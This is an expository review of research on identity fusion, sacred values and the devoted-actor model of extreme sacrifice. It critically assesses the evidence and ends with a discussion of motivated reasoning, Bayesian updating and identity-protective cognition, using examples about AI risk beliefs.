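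People may fuse more readily with groups than with abstractions, because a group's members can make a person feel known. In interviews with imprisoned gang members, those who felt that the rest of the gang understood them were more fused with it, and many described the gang as a family. Fusion can also come from shared suffering, shared genes (identical twins are more fused with each other than fraternal twins) and making simple rhythmic movements in time with other people.

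Fusing with a value is different from holding it sacred. Feigin, Gómez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the target matters* that a person can believe nobody should ever compromise democracy and still not feel that they and democracy are one.

### How strongly fusion predicts extreme commitment

*How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) combined 90 studies with 36,880 participants. The outcomes were mostly willingness to fight, die or make sacrifices for the group, with some measures of extreme protest and hostility to outsiders. Their average correlation with fusion was 0.50, which is large for social psychology and means that fusion statistically accounts for about a quarter of the variation in people's answers. Published and unpublished studies found correlations of similar size, and correcting for publication bias lowered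 the average only to 0.46.

The results varied widely around that average. About 91% of the variation between studies reflected real differences in the correlation rather than chance in who took part. Given the spread that Varmann and colleagues report, the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. They tested whether age, country, type of group and choice of scale explained the variation, but most of it remained unexplained. Spain and the United States supplied 85 of the 106 results, so the average is weak evidence about other countries.

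The comparison with identification supports the theory less clearly. Identification correlated with the same kinds of outcome at 0.37, clearly lower than fusion overall. But fusion had this advantage only in published studies, and there was practically no difference in unpublished ones, as one would expect if researchers or journals had preferred studies that favored fusion. Thirty studies allow a fairer comparison because they measured both in the same people. In those studies, the correlation was 0.48 for fusion and 0.37 for identification. This difference did not depend significantly on whether the studies were published, although with so few studies a moderate dependence would be easy to miss.

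The choice of identification scale also matters. The verbal fusion scale did not significantly outperform Mael and Ashforth's identification scale, the one researchers most often use for comparison. Gómez and others who had developed the theory helped write the meta-analysis, so its reservations do not come from opponents of the theory. It concludes that even the average correlation is probably inflated, because most studies measured fusion and willingness at the same time, and such correlations tend to shrink in experiments and in studies that follow people over time.

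### Threat and justification

*Extreme overvalued beliefs and identities* points out that most people are fused with their families and would risk their lives for a relative. Few of them ever attack anyone. Swann and colleagues say that asking why a fused person defends the group is like asking why people protect their own arms or legs. On this view, the person needs no special motive, but the comparison also suggests that they defend the group only when something threatens it.

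Much of the evidence fits. During a wave of Palestinian stabbings in 2015, Israelis fused with Judaism were more likely to endorse retaliation, especially after attacks. Football supporters fused with their club are more violent towards rival fans but not towards their own families. In the writings of violent extremists, language suggesting fusion tended to occur alongside claims that the group's existence was in danger.

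The usual questionnaire exaggerates this pattern, however. Its items describe only violence in defence of the group, such as hurting others to protect it, so respondents have no way to endorse any other kind.

A threat also does not lead fused people to violence if they believe that violence is wrong. In one study, fusion predicted violent action for the group only among people convinced that violence was justified. Swann and colleagues expect fusion to have little connection with violence in a pacifist group such as the Quakers, and perhaps even to discourage it. *Fusing concept to theory* notes that fused people may also harm members of their own group whom they see as endangering it. Supporters of AI safety and climate activism already believe that the world faces a grave danger, so their views on whether violence is legitimate matter at least as much as how fused they are.

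Feigin and colleagues asked whether it also matters what a person is fused with. They surveyed three separate samples of Spaniards about their country, a leader, or their religion or most cherished value. Then, before the Hamas attack of October 2023, they randomly assigned 834 Jewish Israelis to answer about Israel, an Israeli politician, or a value they associated with Israeli society. Whatever the target, people who were more fused with it were more willing to fight and die for it. But only fusion with the country or the leader was correlated with agreeing that violence in its defence would be acceptable or necessary. In Israel the correlation was 0.31 for the country, 0.36 for the leader, and −0.10 for values, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

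One explanation is that a value cannot be physically injured, so nobody needs to use force to protect it. Another is that people often chose values such as solidarity, social justice and freedom, some of which conflict with violence. The second explanation would not apply to a cause whose followers regard violence as a duty. It is therefore too early to conclude that fusion with a cause is safer than fusion with a group, and people in a movement are likely to be fused with both anyway.

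Fusion may make people friendlier to outsiders. Klein, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Identity fusion can foster intergroup trust and willingness to cooperate*, propose that a close group gives its members the security to deal with strangers, much as secure attachment makes a child more willing to explore. They surveyed 816 people in the Bangsamoro region of the southern Philippines, where Muslims, Christian settlers and indigenous groups have a history of armed conflict. Among people who felt warmly about another group, those who were fused with their own group trusted the other group more than unfused people did, but among people who felt coldly about it, fusion was mostly unrelated to trust or associated with less of it. A second survey, of 1,576 people in Gambia, Pakistan, Tanzania and Uganda, found a similar but small effect on willingness to cooperate.

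Klein and colleagues had expected threat to be the deciding factor, but it predicted the results poorly. Perceived threat from the other group, measured by direct questions, altered the link between fusion and trust in only two of five comparisons in the Philippines, and did not alter the link between fusion and cooperation in the other four countries. General warmth towards the other group predicted the pattern better, as did the belief that working with it would bring benefits. Few respondents reported feeling threatened, which made an effect of threat hard to detect. The team had also planned to study willingness to harm outsiders, but the answers varied too little to analyse. These surveys therefore don't settle whether threat makes fused people violent, though they suggest that fused people don't simply switch between peace and hostility.

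### Objections to the construct

A fair criticism of most of this research is that it measures only what people say they would do. In one study of 92 Spanish students, 74% of the fused students said they would jump in front of a runaway trolley to save five fellow Spaniards, while 79% of the others said they would let the five die. Probably far fewer than three in four would really jump. Some statements on the fusion scale also resemble the outcome. Someone who agrees that they will do more for their country than other members would has already partly answered a question about sacrifice. Gómez and colleagues reply that the fusion items and the sacrifice items form separate clusters, but people who like strong language could still score high on both.

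Defenders can point to people who have already acted. Almost half of a sample of frontline fighters in the 2011 Libyan revolution felt more fused with their battalion than with their families. Jihadist prisoners reported more fusion, and had made greater sacrifices, than Muslims imprisoned for crimes unrelated to terrorism. These findings make it unlikely that fused people only talk about sacrifice, but they do not show that fusion came first. Fighting beside other people could well produce fusion, and Swann and colleagues themselves think extreme acts may strengthen it. Experiments that raised fusion did increase willingness to fight and die, but that willingness was also self-reported.

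Another objection is that fusion is strong identification under a new name, or "identification on steroids". Swann and colleagues reply that fusion differs from strong identification as galloping differs from fast walking, because a galloping horse moves in a different way. This reply depends on evidence that fused people differ in kind from people who identify strongly. Answers to questions about fusion and identification form separate clusters, but this is weak evidence because answers to similarly worded statements tend to cluster whatever they measure. The synergy experiments are better evidence, because strong identification gives no reason to expect that praising a shy teenager would make him more willing to die for Spain.

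The success of Mael and Ashforth's scale can support either side. Feeling personally insulted by criticism of the group resembles fusion, so the scale may measure fusion by accident. Or perhaps any scale worded strongly enough would predict strongly worded commitments equally well. Varmann and colleagues describe both explanations without choosing between them.

Siromahov and Hata (2023), in *Rethinking Identity Fusion*, go further and argue that the measures are unsound. They say that fusion researchers define their central terms in several incompatible ways, and that newer studies increasingly fail to separate fusion from identification at all. They also question whether fusion is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. The two scales give conflicting evidence on this. In Spain, answers to the picture scale fall into two groups, which suggests a distinct state, while scores on the verbal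 scale form a smooth bell curve with no natural point where fusion begins.

Siromahov and Hata's deeper objection is to treating identities as objects inside the mind that can merge. They prefer to interpret the findings through language and culture. On this view, someone who agrees that "My country is me" may be making a patriotic declaration in terms their culture supplies, which researchers misread as a report of an inner union. Fusion theorists can reply that the scale works in Spanish and English and among immigrants from 22 countries, and that a mere figure of speech should not be so stable over six months. But loyal people may keep making loyal declarations, and one such declaration will predict another. A more convincing reply would be to measure people's fusion before they have to choose whether to make a sacrifice, and then see which of them make it.

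## The devoted actor and how the two notions combine

The devoted-actor hypothesis applies to people who hold a value sacred and are fused with a group that shares it. In *The Devoted Actor*, Atran (2016) predicts that people will make serious sacrifices for a sacred value, and may even kill or die for it, particularly when it has become part of the identity of a group with which they are fused. He also predicts that their willingness will not depend on the likely risks or rewards.

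The word "particularly" implies a statistical *interaction*, in which holding a value sacred should raise willingness to sacrifice more among fused people than among others. If the two effects simply added together, "devoted actor" would just be a name for people who score high on both scales.

Atran and his colleagues look for several marks of devotion, of which three are the easiest to observe:

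- *Resistance to material trade-offs.* The person refuses to sell the value, as the absolutists did in the peace-deal experiments.
- *Resistance to social pressure.* The person keeps the value whatever other people think of it.
- *Blindness to ways out.* The person overlooks chances to leave the conflict, including ones that would make their own life better.

The evidence for the last two comes largely from *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, in which Sheikh, Ginges and Atran report two studies with Palestinians. In one, they surveyed 1,200 people, reminding some that Palestinians strongly supported a claim, such as control of their own borders and airspace, and others that Israelis rejected it. Everyone then ranked eight values by importance. People who held the claim sacred were less open to influence than those who did not. This was a mild test, because nobody was told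 that their own side wanted to drop the claim, which is probably the hardest pressure for a loyal member to resist. The second study found that people with sacred values were blind to individual opportunities to escape the conflict. The researchers defined devoted actors in both studies by sacred values alone, so the results cannot show what adding fusion changes.

### Morocco and Spain

Sheikh, Gómez and Atran (2016), in *Empirical Evidence for the Devoted Actor Model*, tested the combination of sacred values and identity fusion in two Moroccan neighbourhoods with a history of militant jihad, Jemaa Mezuak in Tetuan and Sidi Moumen in Casablanca. Five of the seven main plotters of the 2004 Madrid train bombings had lived in Jemaa Mezuak. In July 2014 the researchers approached people in public places and interviewed 260 of them.

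They counted sharia, or Islamic law, as sacred for anyone who said that delaying its full imposition was unacceptable however great the benefits. They measured fusion with the overlapping circles, which here represented the respondent and friends who felt like brothers and sisters. Respondents then rated how willing they would be to lose their job or income, go to jail, use violence, let their children suffer physical punishment, or die to defend sharia. Of the whole sample, 43% were fused with their friends, and these respondents were no more likely than the rest to hold sharia sacred.

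In Sidi Moumen, fused people were more willing to make sacrifices than others, and the gap was wider among those who held sharia sacred. Only people with both traits had an average score above the middle of the scale. In Jemaa Mezuak, so many respondents agreed strongly with every statement that their scores hardly differed, although people with both traits again scored highest, at 6.4 out of 7.

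The Moroccan evidence for an interaction comes from about 130 people in one neighbourhood. If half of them were women, and if fusion and sacredness were unrelated within each sex, the reported percentages imply that only about 17 people had both traits. A similar result for supporting militant jihad is weaker than reported, because the test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.047, not below 0.01 as printed. Participants were also not asked whether the friends in the question about friends held sharia sacred, although the hypothesis is about groups that share the value.

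The Spanish study had 644 online participants. Sheikh and colleagues counted democracy as sacred for the 23% who said no amount of money would get them to declare publicly that they would give it up. This time 46% were fused with a group of close friends. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to write about how the Islamic State and al-Qaeda interpret sharia, as a reminder of a threat. The rest wrote about how they had heard of the study.

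After the reminder, people with both traits were the most willing to make sacrifices for democracy. Without it, hardly anyone was willing to sacrifice anything, so neither trait made a difference. When participants adjusted the muscles of two male figures on a screen, the reminder also led those with both traits to make the Spaniard stronger and the jihadi weaker than others did.

This was a better test than the one in Morocco because the researchers controlled who felt threatened. They could not control who was fused or who held democracy sacred, so people with both traits may have differed in other ways, such as how closely they followed politics.

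### Fighters facing the Islamic State

The same research group went to northern Iraq in early 2016 and interviewed 56 fighters who had taken part in a battle for the village of Kudilah. They were Kurdish Peshmerga, Kurds in the Iraqi army and Sunni Arab militiamen. In that battle, about 90 Islamic State fighters had held off several hundred on the fighters' side, and more than half of the 90 had died. The group had already spoken to captured Islamic State fighters and members of the PKK, but not to enough of them for statistical analysis.

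All 56 fighters held at least one value sacred, such as an independent Kurdistan or the unity of Iraq, and all were fused with at least one group. None had only one of the two traits, so the researchers could not test whether the combination mattered. They instead asked each fighter to choose between a group and a value. On a tablet showing one circle for the group and another for the value, he dragged a small circle standing for himself to one of them. Most (86%) chose at least one value over a group, and 59% chose at least one value over their family.

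Those who chose the value were willing to do more for it. Atran and Gómez (2018), in *What motivates devoted actors to extreme sacrifice, identity fusion, or sacred values?*, treat this as evidence that devotion to a cause can outweigh devotion to a group. But one of the five sacrifices on the list was letting one's family suffer, and a fighter who has just ranked a value above his family has half-answered that question already. (The others were dying, killing civilians, carrying out a suicide attack, and torturing women and children.)

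The fighters had at least acted on their stated commitment. About half had been wounded in battle, and these men endorsed more sacrifices than the rest. Their commitment may have led them to take greater risks, or being wounded may have deepened it.

Most civilians chose differently. In an online follow-up, 545 Spaniards each named a value they held sacred and a group they were fused with, and more than 77% chose family over the value. The minority who put the value first were again more willing to make sacrifices for it. Another follow-up, with 816 Spaniards, produced the same pattern as the earlier Spanish experiment, this time measuring fusion with Spain instead of with friends. After a reminder of the Madrid bombings, people who were fused with Spain and held democracy sacred were the most willing to make sacrifices.

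The researchers also studied spiritual strength, which they had not planned to do until fighters raised it. Atran recounts that when he and his colleagues asked Islamic State and PKK fighters to compare armies by physical strength, the fighters threw down their tablets and said that only spiritual strength mattered, meaning courage and belief in what they were fighting for. Among the 56, those who rated their own side's spiritual strength highly relative to the Islamic State's were more willing to make sacrifices, while ratings of physical strength predicted nothing reliably.

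### Peer pressure and willingness to fight

*Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, by Nafees Hamid and colleagues, complicates the claim that devoted people resist social pressure. The researchers surveyed 146 men in Barcelona's Pakistani community and identified 45 who supported violent jihad and said they were willing to promote it or take part. Thirty agreed to a brain scan. For each man, the team chose six values he held sacred and six he did not, and asked how willing he was to fight and die for each. Their willingness averaged 6.6 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for the others.

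The researchers then showed each man invented figures that he believed were the average answers of the local Pakistani community. For some values, the figure was two points below his own answer. When the men rated the values again, they were less willing to fight and die for those values than before. Their willingness fell about as much for sacred values as for the others, even though they were angrier when the community seemed less willing to fight for a sacred value.

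The men had not necessarily given up the values. The researchers had used resistance to social influence as part of their test for whether a value was sacred, and they asked the men to reconsider only what they would do for it. A person may hold a cause as firmly as ever and still take cues from others about how far to go in defending it. Hamid and colleagues therefore suggest that people trying to prevent violence concentrate on willingness to fight rather than on the value itself.

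It is hard to say how general this is, because the study had only 30 men and no comparison group of less radical people. The researchers also could not properly test whether more militant neighbours would have raised the ratings, because most ratings of sacred values were already near the top of the scale. And the views were attributed to an immigrant community. Fellow militants might have had more influence, or might have lost the men's respect by seeming to waver.

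### Which component does the work

Atran and Gómez argue that fusion and sacred values are separate causes of sacrifice that reinforce each other under threat. They say the two are uncorrelated, and that either can take precedence depending on the circumstances. As an example of a sacred value motivating people without fusion, they cite the Itza' Maya of Guatemala, who go to great trouble to look after their rainforest out of spiritual commitment, although little now binds them together as a group.

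Swann's group found little sign that the combination matters. In *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues (2021) ran six studies on gun control and abortion, five with Americans and one with Spaniards, and analysed answers from 1,272 people. They measured how fused participants were with their position, how strongly they refused to trade it, and how far it rested on moral conviction, meaning a personal sense of right and wrong. Then they asked how willing participants were to fight and die for it.

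When the researchers considered fusion, sacredness and moral conviction together, fusion was the best predictor of willingness to sacrifice in all six studies, though in one it fell just short of statistical significance. Sacredness added a significant amount in only one study, and no study showed an interaction. On its own, sacredness predicted willingness to sacrifice in five of the studies, but much of what it predicted overlapped with what fusion and moral conviction predicted.

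These results fit poorly with the devoted-actor hypothesis but do not test it directly. Participants rated their fusion with a position on guns or abortion, not with a group that shared the position. This may explain why fusion and sacredness were clearly correlated here but not in Morocco, where the fusion questions were about friends and the sacredness questions were about law. The researchers also did not remind anyone of an enemy. Some of the samples were small, with 108 people in one and 113 in another, which makes interactions hard to detect.

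Martel and colleagues say their fusion scale may simply be a better instrument than their sacred-value scale. They add that a statement such as "I am one with my position" may stir people more than one about what they would refuse to sell. Gómez co-wrote this paper and also wrote the defence with Atran, so the two camps overlap.

The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse gives beliefs a much smaller role in *Dying for the group*. He argues that people become fused mainly by going through something terrible together, such as combat or a painful initiation, or by seeing one another as biologically related. Either can make members of the group feel like kin, and when outsiders threaten the group, a fused person may be willing to die to protect it. On this account, a value seems sacred because it has become a sign of belonging to the group.

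Whitehouse points out that secular organisations carried out most suicide attacks until at least 2000. This counts against religion as the explanation but not against sacred values, since a homeland can be sacred to an atheist. He also cites a study of Palestinian Muslims in which people who often attended a mosque were more likely to support suicide attacks, whereas those who often prayed were not. The study only suggests that meeting other worshippers explains the difference, because people who go to a mosque also hear sermons.

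He also objects that researchers measure sacred values and willingness to sacrifice in similar ways, so a correlation between them is unsurprising. Atran and Gómez reply that they ask about trading a value for material gain, which is quite different from asking about suicide attacks. This is a fair answer for the Moroccan study, but a weaker one for the choice between value and family on the front line.

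Boudry (2018) argues in *Dying for your group, or for your ideas?* that Whitehouse's theory cannot explain people who die for an ideology they sincerely believe, such as jihadi terrorists or members of cults who commit mass suicide. Swann and Jetten (2018) object in *Identity fusion "in the wild"* that Whitehouse makes the concept of fusion too narrow by concentrating on two of its causes. The frontline evidence is also hard to reconcile with his view, because a fighter who would abandon his comrades if they gave up a value is treating that value as more than a sign of membership in their group. But combat may have bound those fighters to one another long before anyone asked them to choose between their comrades and a value, so the evidence does not rule out Whitehouse's account of how their devotion began.

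### The 2025 restatement

In his 2025 essay, Atran keeps both components and adds spiritual strength and trust. People fused with a group or value tend to see it as spiritually strong. Seeing it that way is associated with trusting it more, and greater trust is associated with greater willingness to sacrifice. Atran reports this pattern in 17 studies and calls it causal. But surveys that measure all these factors at once cannot establish which comes first, and people may also trust a group more because they have already given up a lot for it.

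Atran also estimates how many people are devoted actors in different places.

| People surveyed | Sacred value | Fused with | Devoted actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of the two Moroccan neighbourhoods, 2014 | Strict sharia | Close friends | About a third |
| Gazans after 15 months of war, 2025 | Sharia as the law of the land | Palestine | About a fifth |
| Spaniards, after a reminder of terrorism | Democracy | Spain | 12% |
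| Taiwanese likely to respond to an invasion, 2025 | Democracy | Taiwan | 49% |

The populations cannot be ranked by these figures, because the samples, values and groups all differ. The Taiwanese sample, for instance, consisted of reservists, emergency workers, community leaders and others whose roles would matter in a war.

The definition has also become looser. In several recent studies, Atran and his colleagues used fusion with a value as a proxy for holding it sacred. Martel and colleagues, however, found that fusion with a cause and refusal to trade it away are related but distinct, so a study that uses one as a proxy for the other can't show whether the refusal contributes anything beyond fusion.

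### Devotion and rationality

The sociologist Max Weber distinguished two kinds of rational action. In *instrumentally rational* action, a person weighs ends, means and side effects against one another. In *value-rational* action, a person consciously does what a value requires for its own sake, whether or not the action will succeed. A captain who goes down with his ship out of honour is acting value-rationally. Weber added that value-rational action always looks irrational from the instrumental point of view, and that it looks more irrational the more absolute the value is.

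Atran's description of devoted actors as people who act from duty fits value-rationality well. He cites a survey that asked 650 Israeli settlers what they would do if a peace agreement required dismantling their settlements. Their willingness to picket or block streets depended on the kind of calculation that rational-choice models predict. In the version of his account published by the Library of Social Science (2016), the same settlers' willingness to use violence depended only on how morally right they thought it was, not on whether it would save their homes.

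Value-rationality does not excuse everything that devoted people do. In another experiment that Atran describes, Americans and Nigerians considered plans to free 100 hostages. Those who judged a diplomatic plan would support it only if it saved a majority, whereas those who judged a military plan required only one survivor. Someone who thinks force is a duty may see no need to count survivors, but a plan that loses 99 hostages fails if its aim is to save them.

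Devotion can also help a group even when it ruins the individual. Atran argues that a weak group facing a stronger enemy may survive only if enough members fight regardless of the odds, since members who each weigh their own chances will have good reason to run. An outsider therefore cannot tell the motive from the act. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae in 480 BCE may have been following a code of honour, but they also helped preserve the Greek alliance by delaying the Persians.

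Devotion can have the same structure whether or not it is admirable. *Fear, Fanaticism, and Fragile Identities*, a philosophical account, defines fanaticism in similar terms, as devotion to a sacred value that defines a person's social identity and that they pursue to extraordinary lengths. Atran says the same elements may also have helped Gandhi and Martin Luther King. A critic who calls someone a fanatic must therefore object to the value or to what the person does for it.

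### From soldiers to office workers

Most of these researchers sought out extreme commitment in militant neighbourhoods, on a front line and among supporters of a terrorist group. Such samples can show how devotion works where it is strong, but not how common it is among software engineers or policy researchers. The Spanish and American samples are closer to those professionals. In the Spanish studies, willingness to sacrifice for democracy was low until the researchers introduced an enemy, and in the American studies the combination of fusion and sacredness had no detectable effect.

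The measures would need to change as well. Nearly every office worker would score at the bottom of a scale that asked about suicide attacks, just as many residents of Jemaa Mezuak scored at the top when the questions were milder. Atran's group already uses different lists of questions for soldiers and civilians. It would be more informative to ask researchers in comfortable jobs whether they would resign, give up company shares or risk arrest. Blindness to ways out would also be harder to recognise, because a professional who stays with a cause may just like the work. A fighter who returns to the front after being wounded has fewer ordinary reasons to do so.

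Threat is the least certain part of the comparison. Atran says his framework may help explain activism and other low-intensity conflicts, but the threats in his group's experiments came from enemies who wanted to destroy what participants valued. A climate scientist or an AI researcher may fear a disaster that nobody intends. Such a danger might bind people together as an enemy does, or only once they have found someone to blame.

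## Refusing to trade and refusing to update

Critics of devoted people often assume that anyone who will not compromise will also not listen to evidence. Most research on devotion cannot show whether they are right, because it measures kinds of refusal other than refusing to listen to evidence.

### Three refusals

Suppose a campaigner is defending a forest from a logging company. If she turns down the company's money to stop, she is refusing to *sell a value*. If she keeps protesting after the courts have approved the logging, she is refusing to *abandon a goal*. If she believes that logging will wipe out the forest's owls, and stays exactly as confident after a careful survey finds owls thriving in logged forests, she is refusing to *revise a belief*.

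Researchers have mostly studied whether people will sell or abandon what they hold sacred. Someone could refuse every trade and endorse every sacrifice in the surveys by Martel and colleagues and by Atran and still change her mind about owls.

People often make one of the three refusals without the others. A doctor who would never take money to let a patient die may change treatments after one good trial, and a captain who goes down with his ship knows that it is sinking. People can also cling to a belief without holding anything sacred. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) gives the example of a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy and would rather not believe it.

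### The argument from sacredness to closed-mindedness

The critics' assumption depends on an argument that they rarely spell out:

1. The person holds a value sacred.
2. A factual belief supports that value.
3. Doubting the belief feels like betraying the value.
4. So the person discounts evidence against the belief.

The first premise is true of some people, and anger at a rising offer is a good sign that someone is one of them. The second is often false. If the campaigner would defend the forest whether or not owls lived there, she can accept the survey without giving up anything she holds sacred. Although consequence insensitivity makes people look closed-minded, it should make facts like these easier for them to accept, because their position does not depend on those facts. She might still resist the survey for a practical reason, if she needs the owls to persuade people who don't care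 about the forest for its own sake.

Some sacred values depend on factual claims. Much of Christianity, for example, makes little sense if the events in the Gospels never happened. But a person who holds human survival sacred should be glad to learn that a threat to it is small. Believing in the danger does nothing for survival itself, though it does support the campaign against the threat and the campaigner's place in it.

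### Forbidden statistics and heretical questions

Experiments by Tetlock and colleagues on thoughts that people treat as off limits support the third premise. A *forbidden base rate* is a group statistic that a good statistician would use but that offends a moral community. In one experiment, 199 students read about an insurance executive who was deciding what to charge homeowners in six towns. Fire or burglary damaged 10% of houses a year in three of the towns and under 1% in the others. Some students also read that 85% of the people in the high-risk towns were Black. Of these students, those with liberal views on race agreed most strongly that the company should charge the same price everywhere, at 6.6 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.9 among moderates. Liberals were less insistent when the high-risk towns were mostly white.

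The liberal students were refusing to use the figures rather than refusing to believe them. They agreed more than others that the company should ignore the statistics even if they were true. But they were no more likely to say that the statistics were wrong, or that equal prices would be more profitable in the long run.

In another experiment, participants played insurance agents and set a price for a homeowner in a high-risk zone. The company needed to charge about $1,000 to make a fair profit. Some participants then learned that 70% of the zone's residents were Black, compared with 10% in the low-risk zone. After learning this, liberals cut their price by $190 on average, and everyone else by $22. They also showed more interest in a rally for racial equality and in African American cultural events than liberals who had not been told the zones' racial makeup. These liberals apparently felt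 that using the zone's risk to set a price had compromised them, although nothing suggests that they changed their minds about the risk of fire.

Tetlock and colleagues found something closer to a refusal to believe when they asked students about religion. A *heretical counterfactual* applies everyday reasoning about cause and effect to a sacred story, such as whether Jesus would have developed a different personality if Joseph had left Mary. Fundamentalist Christians resisted these suggestions most, at 7.4 out of 9, compared with 5.4 among students with middling fundamentalism scores. They were also the most outraged and the most inclined to do more for their church in the coming year. They did not especially object to the same reasoning about ordinary families.

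However, nobody had shown these students any new evidence. If someone already believes that God planned the life of Jesus, that belief gives them good reason to deny that chance could have derailed it. Whether they are discounting evidence depends on how much they should have changed their mind.

### How far evidence should move someone

Bayes' rule gives the right amount. It works with odds, so a credence of 90% becomes odds of 9 to 1. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The rule is:

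new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Anna thinks advanced AI has a 90% chance of escaping human control, and Ben thinks it has a 10% chance. A laboratory then reports that a new method of control has passed a hard test. Anna and Ben agree that the method had a 20% chance of passing if AI will escape control and a 60% chance if it will not. The likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 60, or one third, so each should divide their odds of escape by three. The table adds Carla, who starts at 99%, and Dan, who starts at 50%.

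| Person | Credence before | Odds before | Odds after | Credence after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 99% | 99 to 1 | 33 to 1 | 97% | 2 |
| Anna | 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 15 |
| Dan | 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 25 |
| Ben | 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 27 | 3.6% | 6 |

All four have responded correctly. Carla gave the result exactly as much weight as Dan did, though she looks stubborn because her view has hardly changed. Anna and Ben still disagree by more than 70 points after seeing the same evidence.

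A longer record would reveal more. After five independent results of the same strength, Carla's odds should have fallen from 99 to 1 to about 2 to 5, a credence of 29%. If she is still at 97%, she has not been counting the evidence as she said she would.

In practice, people seldom agree on the likelihood ratio. Anna may barely change her belief because she suspects that the laboratory would have announced a success whatever happened. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, say this is why bias is hard to detect. An observer who doesn't know how someone interprets news cannot tell whether they have responded to it properly. It is also hard to use new evidence to tell people who are confident for good reasons from people who are confident because they want to be.

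### Good news and bad news

*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning that leans towards the conclusion a person wants. If someone reasons this way, welcome and unwelcome news of equal strength should change their beliefs by different amounts.

Suppose Dan thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will escape control, then hears about a series of tests. Each failure is three times as likely if AI will escape control as if it won't, and each success is three times as likely if it won't. One failure and one success should leave him where he began. But suppose he multiplies his odds by 3 after a failure and divides them by only 1.5 after a success. Each pair then doubles his odds. After five pairs, his odds are 32 to 1, or 97%, although the evidence was balanced. If he had used 1.5 for both, he would have updated too little on each result but stayed at 50%.

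The comparison has to use odds because percentage points can mislead. If Anna starts at 90%, an unbiased update should lower her estimate by 15 points after a success but raise it by only 6 after a failure.

Another check works even when people disagree about the likelihood ratio. If a failed test would raise a person's credence in danger, a passed test must lower it at least slightly. Someone whose credence would rise after a failure but stay the same after a pass is making a mistake, however reliable the test is. It helps to ask people before the result comes out how each result would change their credence. Neither check can detect bias in a person's starting credence.

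Laboratory experiments can make welcome and unwelcome news equally strong as evidence. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) asked people for an estimate that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower, and judged whether the message was reliable. Their estimate gave them no reason to trust one message over the other, but they tended to trust the one that supported what they wanted to believe.

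Tetlock (1998) found a similar pattern among experts on history and politics. They rejected suggestions that history had nearly turned out differently when this would have undermined their theories, but when their own forecasts failed, they readily said that the predicted event had nearly happened. The tendency was stronger in experts who liked simple, settled answers. However, the examples concerned different events, so the evidence may have been better for some near misses than for others.

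### Identity-protective reasoning

Political identity may bias people in the same way. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested whether people reason to protect their standing in a group, which they call *identity-protective cognition*. They gave people a table of invented results and asked what it showed.

*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the task. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Many people compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the figures favour gun control.

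In the original experiment, people who were good with numbers did better than others on a neutral version about skin cream, but on the gun version they did better only when the right answer suited their politics. The most numerate people were therefore the most polarised. Kahan and colleagues took this as a sign that people use their reasoning ability to defend their side, which would be a problem for any movement that prides itself on its reasoning.

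That finding has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one independent team that replicated it, six that failed to and three with mixed results. They then tested 2,355 Americans from a nationally representative panel on gun control and four other disputed issues. Numerate people did better by practically the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs with what Bayes' rule required and found a closer match among analytic thinkers.

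Stagnaro and colleagues did find a simpler form of the bias. People were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Controlling for what they already believed about the policy reduced this gap only to 8 points, so prior beliefs do not seem to explain it.

Some of this bias may come from difficult arithmetic. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) asked participants to interpret a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms affected support for extremism. Participants were more likely to get the right answer when it fitted their ideology. Instructions for doing the calculation barely helped, but adding the percentages to the table greatly reduced the bias. People who find the calculation too hard may fall back on what they already think, but will often accept the answer once they can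 see it. This is easier to fix than a determination to protect one's identity.

### Fusion and the stolen election

Most of these experiments classified people by politics rather than by devotion. *Appendix for "The Power of Trump's Big Lie"* describes a survey of Trump voters that comes closer to the question, because it measured identity fusion first and belief later. The survey included 402 people in November 2020, 284 of them in January 2021 and 130 in early 2024. It measured fusion with statements such as "Donald Trump is me". The last two rounds also measured belief that the 2020 election had been stolen, with statements such as "Millions of fake ballots were cast for Joe Biden."

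Early fusion predicted how belief in the stolen-election claim later changed. Among people with otherwise similar attitudes, each extra point of fusion in November 2020, on a seven-point scale, went with a change in belief between 2021 and 2024 that was about 0.2 points more favourable to the claim.

The researchers describe this as deepening belief and report an average rise of 0.40 points. But the averages in their appendix fall, from 4.47 in January 2021 to 4.11 in 2024. Both could be right if the people who dropped out after January 2021 were much firmer believers at that point than those who stayed, averaging roughly 5.1 compared with 3.7. That would be surprising, because people who left the survey had started out less fused with Trump. Perhaps fused supporters lost their conviction more slowly than others, rather than growing more convinced.

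The researchers also think that believing the claim strengthened fusion in return. But in one of their own models, among people who were equally fused in January 2021, those who believed the claim more strongly were less fused three years later.

Even a clear rise in belief would not show that fused supporters had discounted evidence, because the survey presented none. They may have heard the claim more often from people they trusted. Some may also have been showing loyalty rather than reporting what they thought, a possibility that *Donald Trump and the Lie* (2023) raises about its own results.

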